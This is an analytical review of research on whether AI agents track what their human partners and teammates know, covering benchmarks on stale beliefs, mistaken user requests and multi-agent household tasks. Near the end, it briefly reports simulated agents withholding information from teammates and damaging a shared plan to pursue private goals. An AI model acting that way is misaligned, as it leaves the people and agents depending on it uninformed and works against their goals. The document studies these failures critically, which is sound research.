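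The models did much better when Yang and colleagues told them to pay attention to what each character knew. Average accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points on the first task and 12.6 on the second, and the best model reached 85% on the first. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models don't understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge, but one added instruction is unlikely to have taught them that. It seems more likely that the models can often work out who knows what but don't do it unless prompted. This would still be a serious weakness in an agent, because a user who has missed an update can't point it out.

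The first task's results are harder to interpret because the correct answer is always the action of someone who lacks the information. A model that assumed every character was ignorant would score 100%, and the added instruction may have helped partly by pushing models towards that assumption. The second task is less vulnerable to this problem because half of its stories are sound, so a model gains nothing by assuming they are all flawed.

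Some of the questions are also doubtful, even though human annotators had revised about 40% of the material. In one story, the narrator finds a green button marked in symbols "I can't read", but then explains what they mean. According to the answer key, the narrator doesn't know what the button does. All six models whose answers Yang and colleagues show for this story chose the other option, perhaps because of the narrator's explanation. Another question is about whether David will go ahead with a public proposal, but there is no proposal in the story, nor anyone called David.

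No chimpanzees took part in the study. The title refers to the view that apes cannot track what others know, which is itself disputed.

### Keeping a ledger of what each person observed

If models often fail to check who knows what, one remedy is to make that check a separate step. Some earlier methods had the model delete every event that a character missed and answer from what remained. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, found that the model can delete the wrong events. They instead told it to state what the character does and doesn't know, and then reason from that. On FANToM's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 scored 27.0% with one of the deletion methods, 49.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 58.1% with Jeon and Lee's instructions. The newest model they tested was GPT-4o, so the benefit for current models may be smaller.

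Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, moved much of the work out of the model's free-form reasoning and into a structured ledger. The "user" here is a character in a story. The system works as follows:

1. The language model helps to turn the story into a list of events, including who was present and who received each message.
2. The system works out which events the character could observe.
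3. It updates the character's belief after each event, using only what they observed.
4. It rejects any answer that would require the character to know something they had no access to.
5. The language model checks the result, and answers the question itself if the rules cannot.

The third step follows this formula:

Bₜ = Γ(Bₜ₋₁, Oₜ)

Here Bₜ is the character's belief after event t, Oₜ is what they observed of that event, and Γ is the set of rules for updating a belief. If they observed nothing relevant, the old belief stays in place. A ledger for Maya's belief about the time limit would look like this:

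| Time | Event | Did Maya observe it? | Maya's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The settings page shows 30 seconds | Yes | 30 seconds |
| 11:20 | The agent changes the limit to 300 seconds | No | 30 seconds |
| 11:20 | The agent posts a notice | No, she never opens it | 30 seconds |

The results were much better than those of the models alone. These are average scores over five benchmarks:

| Model | Answering directly | Told to keep a ledger in its reasoning | UserHarness |
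|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 37.6% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 50.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 77.7% | 95.6% |

Telling a model to keep a ledger helped GPT-5.4 a little and made the small Llama model worse, so the benefit depends on the external structure. That structure also had to limit the model's freedom to replace the system's answers. When Qian and colleagues let models replace them freely, accuracy fell, because many of the answers the models rejected were right.

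These scores don't mean that the problem is nearly solved. Qian and colleagues also ran the rules without a language model and averaged 75.6%, higher than GPT-5.4 did when answering directly. The rules alone scored 100% on ToMi, a benchmark of computer-generated stories modelled on the Sally-Anne task. On BigToM, whose stories are more varied, they scored only 6.75%, and adding Qwen3-32B raised this to 95.4%. Qian and colleagues had tailored the rules to each benchmark and refined the version without a model by looking at the test questions, though not the answers. They warn that some existing benchmarks may exaggerate models' theory of mind, but FANToM was not among the five benchmarks they used.

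The rules also assume that people notice and remember everything they could observe. That works for characters in a short story, but not for real people, as Kolb and Feigh's cooking game showed.

### From reader to participant

In FANToM, the model reads the whole conversation, including what was said while each person was away. It can therefore know things a character doesn't, but no character can have heard anything the model hasn't read. An agent, however, can miss things its human partner has heard. Maya's 13:00 meeting about postponing the switch would not appear in her agent's ledger, because the agent wasn't there.

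Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, published in November 2026, tests an assistant without this complete view. Several simulated agents interact, one of them with a hidden motive. Another plays the user and describes the events to the assistant, which has to infer the motive from that one-sided account. The researchers set the motive in advance, so they know the right answer. However, the test concerns a third party's motive, not what the user knows.

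A working agent also has to take part in the conversation, and it may do this poorly even if it understands what was said. *MP-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents in recorded group conversations. Models understood the conversations well when they didn't have to respond in real time, but performed at near-random levels when they had to participate. Each task covers only one decision at the end of a clip, so it doesn't show how an agent would do over a longer exchange. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) has a model write instructions for each member of a team of agents before the work starts, so the model must decide what each one needs to know.

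Over a long task, an agent must also remember what it told each person. *GroupMemBench* (2026) tests the systems that agents use to store and retrieve memories of group conversations. None scored above 28% on questions about decisions that the group had later changed. One system, Mem0, scored less than 5% because it stored new statements alongside outdated ones without reconciling them by speaker. *GroupMemBench* attributes the wider problem to memory systems designed for a single user, which reduce a conversation to separate facts and lose the structure of the group. If Maya's agent stored only the fact that the time limit is 300 seconds, it would have no record of whether she had heard about it.

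## Do assistants notice that a user is acting on an outdated or mistaken belief?

Often the only sign of a user's mistaken belief is a request that would make sense if the belief were true. Suppose a programmer gets an error because Python can't find a package, and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own set of packages. If the agent simply does as asked, the error will come back.

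Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *BASIS*. They also looked for similar problems in 100 real conversations between developers and coding agents. Annotators judged that 47 of the conversations began with an instruction that was incomplete, incorrect or both. They attributed 25 of these to the developer's limited view of the project and 17 to the developer's preferences, experience or expertise. The agent recognized the problem and acted on it in only 9 of the 47. In 22 it followed the instruction literally, and in 16 it asked for clarification without questioning the developer's mistaken framing.

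The 47% figure probably overestimates how often users are mistaken. Twenty-four of the instructions only left something out, which a developer may do expecting the agent to fill it in. The sample also included only conversations of more than eight turns, and a poor first instruction is one reason a conversation runs long.

### Inferring the belief behind a request

The BASIS benchmark, which Ruan and colleagues first published as SynchToM, contains 390 invented cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about education and 70 about cultural knowledge. Language models wrote them as follows:

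1. A problem from an existing dataset supplies the true state and the user's background.
2. The model writes what the user can see, a mistaken belief that someone with this background might form, and a request based on that belief.
3. It then writes ten turns in which the user acts on the belief and sees the results.

The tested model receives what the user sees, the request, and the first 0, 5 or 10 turns of the conversation. It has to name the user's belief, describe the relevant background and propose a solution. It does not receive the true state, so it has to work out what is wrong.

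The inference multiplies how common a belief is by how well it explains the user's actions, the same rule that accounted for what Maya's message revealed about her.

Say the programmer tries an ordinary installation, sees a message that the package is already there, and then forces a fresh installation. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| What the programmer might believe | Probability beforehand | Chance of forcing an installation, given this belief | Probability afterwards |
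|---|---|---|---|
| The package is missing | 60% | 10% | 32% |
| The package is damaged | 20% | 60% | 63% |
| The program is using the wrong environment | 20% | 5% | 5% |

The last row is the true explanation and the one the programmer is least likely to have in mind. The agent needs to get both right, fixing the wrong environment and explaining the supposed damage to the programmer. Ruan and colleagues use the rule to describe the task, and the models they tested did not have to calculate anything.

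They scored each answer against a checklist written for that case. These are average scores over the four domains:

| Model | Solution when asked only for help | Solution when also asked to infer the belief | The same, with ten turns of history | Belief, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 37% | 68% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33% | 38% | 69% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42% | 48% | 62% | 66% |
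| Qwen3.8-27B | 20% | 31% | 62% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5% | 11% | 28% | 37% |

The user's background was the hardest part. Even with the whole history, no model averaged more than 47% on it.

Asking models about the user's belief improved every model's average solution score. More reasoning in general doesn't explain this, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26% when told to think step by step. But the question also hints that the belief may be wrong, which an agent wouldn't be told during actual work. The scoring may also contribute to the improvement, because the instructions for writing the checklists require an answer to refute the user's misconception explicitly. A model that fixed the right thing without mentioning the misconception could therefore lose points.

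The history helped much more, but it contains evidence about both the problem and the user. In one case, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock concentrate. By the tenth turn the attempt has failed completely, so a model that ignored the cook's beliefs could still infer that the paste won't dissolve. InternLM accepted the plan and suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch. GPT-5 recognized that the cook had mistaken a dipping sauce for a soup base.

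This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol's solution score rose by 31 points with the full history, while its belief score rose by only 14. The low scores without any history are also hard to interpret, because some cases may not contain enough evidence. Human raters judged that a reader could infer most of the checklist items, but they could see all ten turns.

### Does knowing the belief help a model solve the problem?

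When Ruan and colleagues gave models the user's actual belief, actual background, or both, the models' solutions generally improved. When the belief and background came from a different case, average scores fell. Ruan and colleagues conclude that good solutions depend partly on information about the user's mental state that fits the situation.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. A description of someone's mistake often reveals much of the answer because it identifies the assumption to check. An irrelevant description of a cook in a database problem would probably distract a model whether or not it normally takes users into account. A fairer comparison would give the model an equally useful hint about the fault without mentioning the user.

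They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 6,522 further cases, rewarding it for the right format, belief, background and solution. With ten turns of history, its average solution score rose from 32% to 41% and its belief score from 34% to 45%. Solutions also improved on the cultural cases, from 25% to 34%, although the training data included none from that domain, so the model learned more than facts about the training topics. Because training rewarded beliefs and solutions together, the result doesn't show whether learning to infer beliefs caused the better solutions.

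A model can describe a user's mistaken belief correctly and still adopt it, as one pair of answers shows. A developer's web application connects to its database, but a command-line tool with the same settings fails with a certificate error. The developer thinks the tool is misreading the paths to the certificate files and asks the agent to rewrite them, but the tool never receives the certificate settings. Both the original and the trained Qwen3-8B described the developer's belief correctly. The original model then gave that belief as its own diagnosis, while the trained model looked further and found the missing settings.

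The model adopted the user's belief instead of attributing its own to the user, which is the reverse of the usual mistake on the Sally-Anne task. Ruan and colleagues chose this example afterwards from five runs, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

The benchmark is probably easier than real use because its cases were screened for clarity. GPT-5.2 checked, among other things, whether the user's actions pointed to one specific belief, and cases that scored poorly were rewritten. Real behaviour often fits several beliefs equally well. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the six models tested. People agreed with 83% to 87% of its judgments in a sample of 300, but they used the same checklists, so their agreement doesn't show that the checklists were right.

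### Is the agent out of date, or only the user?

Suppose Maya asks her agent to write in the developers' guide that every query stops after 30 seconds, but the limit has changed to 300. If the agent writes this, it may not know about the change, or it may know and not have noticed that Maya thinks otherwise. The sentence in the guide would be the same in both cases, but the remedies are different. An agent with old information needs to check the server again, which wouldn't help an agent that already has the right number.

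A control question can distinguish between them, as it did for the children in the Sally-Anne task. The researcher copies the agent with its full history and asks the copy what the limit is, because asking the original agent could prompt it to check.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose own information goes out of date. In one task, an agent reads the location of a clinic session, the location changes without notice, and the agent then has to book a suitable appointment. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts when it got no further information, in 2 of 16 when the booking page included a reminder to check the original record, and in 15 of 16 when the page showed the new location.

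In a second task, the limit on an insurance payment changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 rechecked the policy unprompted and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got only one of ten right, but nine of ten when the approval page showed the current policy again. The users' beliefs play no part in either task, so an agent could pass every time without a model of what the user knows.

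*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing both problems. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an old statement by a user and a later one that makes it obsolete without openly contradicting it. For example, a user says they love cycling to work, and later mentions that a doctor wants their leg to stay in a cast for six more weeks. In half the scenarios, both statements are about the same thing, such as where the user lives. In the other half, as in the cycling example, the model has to infer that one change affects something else. The two statements appear among 50 chat sessions totalling about 150,000 tokens (word fragments).

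The model then answers three questions in separate calls:

- **A direct question:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **A request with an outdated premise:** Since the user enjoys their daily ride, can you recommend a new scenic route to work for tomorrow?
- **An ordinary request:** I have a meeting at the office tomorrow morning, so what is the best way to get there?

Here are the scores of three language models and two memory systems, averaged over both halves:

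| System | Direct question | Outdated premise | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

All three models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. Greater size alone may not solve the problem, because *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) found that larger models sometimes rely more on outdated memories and sometimes less.

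Comparing the first two columns helps separate the two problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the direct question correctly 80.5% of the time but handled the outdated premise correctly only 22% of the time. So in at least 58% of scenarios, it could identify the old information as outdated when asked directly, but still went along with a request that relied on it. GPT-5.4 failed the direct question in 78% of scenarios, so most of its failures began with its own misunderstanding of the facts. However, a direct question prompts the model to check for the change, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had noticed it beforehand.

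Chao and colleagues told the model that wrote the outdated requests to make them sound like they came from "someone who completely missed" the later statement. But the requests refer to "the user" in the third person, and the user knows about their own broken leg, so the mistaken person is an unnamed third party. STALE therefore shows how easily a false premise can mislead a model, but it doesn't test whether the model can tell that its own user has missed an update.

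### How a mistaken request can mislead the agent's memory

LightMem stores facts from earlier conversations and retrieves those that seem relevant to a new request. In one scenario, a user has moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem answered that the user had moved when asked directly, but it gave advice about Seattle when the user asked for neighbourhood resources there. The old memory ranked first among those retrieved for that request, and the highest-ranked memory about Austin was tenth.

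Across all the scenarios, LightMem retrieved the newer evidence for 77.5% of the outdated requests but still gave the wrong answer in 99% of those cases. A request based on a stale belief contains the words of that belief, which favour the old memory. A user's stale belief can therefore make the agent behave as if its own information were out of date, even when the right information is in its memory.

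Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, checks which memories are still true when new information arrives and marks the rest as out of date. It then rejects requests that depend on the outdated ones. This raised the score on outdated premises to 76.5%, from zero for GPT-4o-mini, the language model it runs on, but helped much less with ordinary requests. CUPMem also keeps outdated memories instead of deleting them, which would be useful for a partner model. Maya's agent needs the correct time limit to do its work and the old one to track what she might still believe.

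The scenarios in STALE are artificial, although people reviewed and edited them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and also scored highest among the plain LLMs. A smaller Gemini model judged the answers. It agreed with people on 95.8% of 240 responses and was usually stricter than they were when it disagreed.

Some of the answers are open to dispute. In one example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later mentions that the dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and they found it in their boot. This is supposed to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday, so the best reply might be to ask whether they have moved.

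### Correcting a fact without understanding the person

*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studies real users' mistakes, which are less tidy than invented ones. It uses 1,103 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each of which clinicians had responded to by correcting an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. It records separately whether a language model's response addressed the false assumption and whether it still gave advice that treated the assumption as true.

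Many responses corrected the user's mistaken belief but also helped them act on it. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asked how to remove a splinter from a toe that had turned red, which could be an emergency for someone with diabetes. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to do it. A test that checked only for a correction would have passed this response. Sambara and colleagues found that models often failed to redirect the patient even after detecting the problem. In earlier tests of older models, *Cancer-Myth* (2025) found that no model corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions in patients' questions about cancer.

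GPT-5 was also the judge in *MedRedFlag*, and it helped select the questions. Physicians agreed with 93% of its judgments, which is reassuring. But the selection has a separate bias, because a question could enter the dataset only if a clinician had noticed the mistake and responded to it.

A model could correct every false statement a user makes without considering the user, by comparing each statement with the facts and objecting to those that don't match. Nguyen and Salim (2026) show in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* that fact-checking can interfere with recognizing a belief. They gave ten open-weight models a statement such as "I believe that X", followed by "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true.

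When the user's statement expressed a belief that X, and X was false, the models answered yes to "Do I believe that X?" only 48.3% of the time. An instruction not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%, while an instruction to check them lowered it to 37.2%. The models could evidently recognize the belief, but often answered as if asked whether X was true. "Do I believe that X?" is an odd question, though, and a helpful listener might well take it as a question about X. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

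Models can fail in opposite ways. In STALE, they accept a false premise and act on it, while in Nguyen and Salim's test, they reject the false claim so firmly that they deny the user believes it. An agent with a good model of its partner has to represent both that the claim is false and that the user believes it.

Noticing a user's mistake is also difficult in live tasks. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants as they watch a simulated user cook, tidy a house or change phone settings. At planned moments the user makes a mistake, such as skipping a step or using the wrong ingredient, and the assistant has to notice it from what it sees. The simulation keeps running while the assistant thinks, so a correct warning can come too late. Across 315 scenarios, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, helped users finish 53.5% of tasks in time.

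An assistant can detect a wrong ingredient by comparing the user's actions with the recipe, without knowing whether the user misread the recipe, forgot it or picked up the wrong jar. The simulated user doesn't have a false belief, since it receives private information that the mistake is there to test the assistant.

BASIS and STALE also lack cases in which the user is right. Every request in BASIS rests on a mistaken belief, and every old statement in STALE has become obsolete. A model that always suspected the user of being wrong would have an advantage on both, but it would be exhausting to work with and might "correct" a user who knows more than it does. Maya's agent would do this if it insisted that the switch to the new server was still scheduled for tonight.

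A better test would use pairs of cases that differ only in what the user knows. Suppose the time limit on queries has been raised from 30 seconds to 300, and the agent has sent Maya a notice about the change. She later writes, "Please make sure that queries stop after 30 seconds." In one version, she has replied to the notice, so she probably wants the old limit back. In the other, she never opened it, so she probably thinks the limit is still 30 seconds and wants the agent to confirm that it works. An agent that checked only the current limit would respond the same way both times. An agent with a good model of what Maya knows would lower the limit in the first case. In the second, it would tell her about the change and ask what she wanted to do.

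## Do agents tell their partners what they need to know?

An agent always knows things that its partner doesn't, and most of these gaps are harmless. Maya doesn't need to know which table her agent is currently copying, but before she turns off the old server, she needs to know that the copying is unfinished. Even an agent with a perfect model of what its partner knows would have to decide which of these things to tell its partner.

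### When does a gap matter?

Researchers who write planning software for robots have given an exact answer. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, describe a planner that works out a task for a robot and a person together. It keeps track of both the true state and what the person believes, and treats a belief divergence as relevant in two cases:

- The belief changes what the person can do next. They might try something that cannot work, or wait for something that has already happened.
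- An action would have a different effect from the one the person expects.

In the first case, the set of actions the person could take if their belief b were true differs from the set they could take in the true state s: Actions(b) ≠ Actions(s).

The planner also predicts what the person will find out without help. People can see the results of some actions afterwards, but they know about others only if they were watching. In the cooking example, the robot turns on the stove and salts the water. The person fetches pasta from the next room and may pour it in only once both of those things are done. Suppose the person leaves before the robot has done either:

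| Fact when the person returns | Can they see it? | Do they need to know it? | Does the robot tell them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stove is on | Yes | Yes | No |
| The water is salted | No | Yes | Yes |

If the robot said nothing about the salt, the person would wait for it to add some, and the pasta would never go in. If the robot had salted the water before the person left, they would have seen it and wouldn't need a message.

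In another version, the pasta is already in the kitchen, but the person still thinks it is in the next room. This outdated belief is relevant because the person would look in the wrong place. The robot still says nothing, because the person is standing in the kitchen and will see the pasta.

When a message is necessary, the planner lists every fact the person is wrong about. It tries correcting one fact, then two, and so on, and stops at the first set that leaves the person with no false beliefs that affect the next step. The household robot described earlier used a language model to make a similar choice.

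Favier and colleagues tested the planner on 512 starting situations in each of two tasks, cooking and packing boxes. In seven-eighths of them, the person and the robot began with different beliefs. The planner always found a workable plan, while an older version that assumed everyone knows about every action found one 22% of the time. About 62% of the new plans included a message. No people took part, and the simulated person notices everything in view and forgets nothing, so the results show that the rule is consistent but not that it correctly predicts what a real person would notice.

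The rule would need changes for a long task because it considers only what the person could do next. It might ignore Maya's belief about the query time limit, which could cause a problem two weeks later when a developer asks her about it. Favier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the planner.

Deletions are also difficult because they leave nothing to see. If the person wrongly believes the pasta is in the kitchen, the planner cannot predict that they will notice it is missing when they look around. Maya is even less likely to notice that a folder of old export files is gone. An agent should therefore be slower to assume that its partner will notice a deletion than an addition.

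The planner also assumes that the robot always knows the truth, but in most projects each partner has only part of the information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each puts the chance of a match at 50%. They would learn nothing by exchanging those estimates, so one of them has to name the connector it knows about. Likewise, if Maya's agent names the export files it deleted, Tom can work out that his dashboard is affected, even though the agent cannot.

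### Partners who separate and meet again

The 2022 planner assumes that the person holds one definite belief about each fact. But someone who has been away often knows that things may have changed, without knowing how. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) extends the planner to cover this case. The extended planner keeps a list of all the situations the person would consider possible and shortens it when the person returns.

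In their example, a person and a robot sort cubes into two boxes. Cubes from different tables must go in different boxes, but it doesn't matter which box is used for which table. The robot stays at the main table, which has a red cube on it:

1. The person goes to another table to fetch a white cube. Meanwhile, the robot puts the red cube in box 1.
2. As far as the person knows, the red cube could be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2.
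3. The person returns and sees that the cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, which leaves the two boxes.
4. If the boxes are transparent, the person can see the cube and put the white one in the other box. If they are opaque, the person doesn't know which box to use.

With opaque boxes, the robot can say that box 2 is empty, or wait for the person to ask. If the main table also has a yellow cube, the robot can also hold on to that cube until the person is back and then put it in box 1 in front of them, which shows where the main table's cubes belong. Maya's agent could similarly postpone its clean-up script until she is out of her meeting and can object.

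The planner can wait for a question because the person knows what information they're missing. The earlier planner would have spoken as soon as it met the person, in case they acted on an outdated belief. Waiting would not work with Maya, who believes the copying is complete and so has no reason to ask about it.

Listing every possible history quickly becomes impractical, because a robot that has m choices at each step and takes K steps unseen can produce up to m^K of them. With three choices per step, four steps give up to 81 histories and 20 steps give up to about 3.5 billion. In the version with three cubes and opaque boxes, planning took about 16 minutes when the robot could take two unseen actions and about three and a half hours when it could take four. Shekhar and colleagues recommend the method for short, face-to-face work, and they had not yet reported a test of it with people. An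 agent that takes hundreds of steps while its user is away would have to limit its tracking to the few facts the user is likely to rely on.

### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

These planners use their partner models by design, because one part of the program estimates what the person believes and another part plans from that estimate. A language model has no such fixed connection, so it may answer a question about its partner correctly and then fail to use the answer when it acts.

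Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, introduced the terms literal and functional theory of mind for these two abilities. They define literal theory of mind as the ability to predict what others will do, and measure the error like this:

literal loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Here a₁ to a_T are the partner's actions over T steps, and â₁ to â_T are the agent's predictions of them. The function φ turns actions into whatever the researcher wants to compare, which may be the actions themselves or the beliefs behind them. D measures how far the result for the predicted actions is from the result for the actual ones.

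Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to a particular partner. Its measure is regret, the reward the agent lost by not responding in the best way:

functional regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over steps 1 to T

Here rₜ is the agent's reward at step t, and r*ₜ is what the best response to this partner would have earned.

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so playing at random would cost about 1 point of regret per round. They compared the models with a simple program that learned from past rounds:

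| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

In rock paper scissors, Llama 2 almost always predicted that its opponent would play rock, but it played little better than at random. Riemer and colleagues conclude that most theory of mind benchmarks for language models are "broken". We test people with questions because we expect them to act on the understanding their answers show, and language models may not.

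One reply from game theory is that choosing each move a third of the time is the safest strategy, since no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues answer that this strategy makes sense against a perfect opponent but misses points it could win against a predictable one, and people seldom behave perfectly. Their answer seems right for an assistant, since its user wants it to adapt to them.

Another reply is that predictions are enough when a person only wants insight and will make the decision themselves. If Maya asks her agent what Tom probably knows, a correct answer is all she needs. But for most of the day she isn't asking, and the agent has to decide whether to speak.

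A more serious difficulty is that an agent may get a poor functional score for reasons other than misunderstanding its partner. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner's next move would be, its regret was still 0.238, nearly three times that of the simple program. The model had been told the move but failed to work out which move of its own would win. Likewise, an agent that fails to warn its user may have understood the user well but planned badly.

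Good results are also ambiguous, because an agent can do well without an accurate model of its partner. The DeepSeek model, which had been trained to reason before answering, did slightly better than the simple program even though it often predicted the wrong move. It may have learned which move kept winning without representing its partner at all. When the partner's moves depended on what had happened before, the model's regret rose to 0.906. Similarly, an agent that always lists every deleted file would tell Maya about the export files without knowing anything about her.

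*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) points out that agents sharing a physical task may coordinate well by reacting to what their partner is visibly doing, which researchers can easily mistake for predicting what the partner will do next. *DialToM* (2026) bases its benchmark on the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind, but it counts forecasting how a conversation will develop as functional. Under Riemer and colleagues' definitions, a forecast is literal unless the agent acts on it.

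The language models in these games are old, and the partner had no false beliefs or missing information. The experiment shows that an agent's actions can be inconsistent with its predictions, but it doesn't measure how often an agent fails to tell its partner something important.

### EnactToM: household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of agents in a simulated house. The 300 tasks involve jobs such as putting a bowl on a particular table or opening a fridge. Most teams have three members. Each member has private information, such as which cabinet is the right one, and cannot enter certain rooms. Each can send only a few messages, and in 57% of the tasks, some members cannot contact each other directly.

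Each task also has knowledge goals, written with the operator K:

- K_Maya(the copying is unfinished) means that Maya knows the copying is unfinished.
- K_agent(K_Maya(the copying is unfinished)) means that the agent knows that Maya knows.
- K_Tom(K_agent(K_Maya(the copying is unfinished))) means that Tom knows that the agent knows that Maya knows.

The benchmark includes goals at all three depths. It counts an agent as knowing a fact if the agent has observed it or received a message about it. This rule is reasonable for software that processes every message, but applying it to a person would repeat the mistake Maya's agent made with the unopened notice.

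Juneja and colleagues generated the tasks automatically:

1. A coding agent writes the goals, then a description for the whole team and the private information for each member.
2. Software checks that the task is valid and that its knowledge goals have the intended depth.
3. Two language models judge its quality, including whether every member is necessary.
4. In a control run, agents attempt the task with all the secrets revealed to everyone. If they fail, Juneja and colleagues reject the task.

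The control run separates problems with information from problems with moving around and handling objects. Without it, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible even with full information. The tested teams then had twice as many turns and messages as the control run.

But the control run shows only that some agents could do the task when they knew everything. A weaker model might fail even with all the secrets revealed. To measure how much the missing information matters for a given model, researchers would have to run that model both with and without the secrets.

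### How large is the gap between saying and doing?

A task counted as solved if the team achieved all its physical goals. At the end of each run, the agents also answered questions about what their teammates knew, based on the knowledge goals. Each model attempted each task three times. There were two sets of tasks, standard and hard, and these are the average scores for single runs:

| Model | Standard: tasks solved | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks solved | Hard: belief questions |
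|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

On the hard set, no model solved any task in all three runs. Juneja and colleagues emphasize this result because they want coordination to be reliable. But it adds little to the single-run scores, because a model that solves 5% of tasks per run would, if its successes were independent, solve a given task in all three runs only about once in 8,000 attempts.

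The paper's abstract correctly says that the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions in the hard set. Its introduction says they answered "up to 45.0%" correctly, but 45.0% is the average of the seven scores in the last column, and the highest is 63.3%.

On the hard set, every model did much better on the questions than on the tasks. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models knew what their teammates needed and failed to act on it, because a task requires a series of correct steps. An agent that got each of ten necessary steps right 75% of the time would finish only about 6% of tasks, even if its understanding never changed from one step to the next.

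The pattern is different on the standard set. Gemini Flash solved 42.5% of those tasks but passed only 27.5% of the belief tests. Gemini Pro also did better on the tasks than on the belief tests, as did Kimi and DeepSeek by small margins, while GPT-5.4 scored the same on both. All seven models scored higher on belief questions in the hard set than in the standard set, so the hard set's questions were probably easier. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which tasks and questions the researchers used.

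The way Juneja and colleagues made the hard tasks also affects the result. They gave the coding agent examples of earlier tasks, and current models had failed 90% of these for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. This is a sensible way to keep a benchmark useful as models improve, but it makes low scores likely. The hard set can show what kinds of mistakes remain, but not how often agents make them in ordinary work.

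The scores are also less precise than 150 tasks per set would suggest. The percentages and margins of error are consistent with about 40 tasks per set. Three models (Kimi, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek) had incomplete runs, and the missing attempts counted as failures, so their true scores may be higher.

### Five ways that coordination failed

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 of them to problems with handling knowledge. They describe five types:

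- **Withholding important information (7 cases):** One agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged in but spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone. By then, a teammate had guessed the wrong cabinet and another had put the frame there.
- **Breaking a chain of knowledge (8 cases):** An agent opened a fridge but never told the teammate who needed to know that it was open.
- **Mishandling private goals:** Some agents damaged the shared plan to achieve a private goal, and others revealed the goal so early that teammates could block it.
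- **Wasting messages (4 cases):** An agent knew which table a glass should go on. It tried to tell a teammate it couldn't reach, then used its message to the one it could reach on something less important.
- **Ignoring a partner's limits:** An agent twice asked a teammate to put a bowl down in a kitchen that the teammate could not enter.

The picture frame example is the clearest case of a partner acting without information it needed. The agent eventually sent the right message, so it would have passed a test that only checked whether it had shared the fact. Maya's agent would make the same mistake if it first reported the unfinished copying at the end of the day, after she had told the finance team that the new server was ready. The teammate who guessed was also at fault because it could have asked, and a team's score cannot show which member should have acted differently.

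The fridge example is less convincing as an explanation of failure. Only physical goals counted towards success, and the fridge was open. The team probably failed because the agents were still looking for a bottle late in the run. Keeping quiet about the fridge would have lowered only the belief score.

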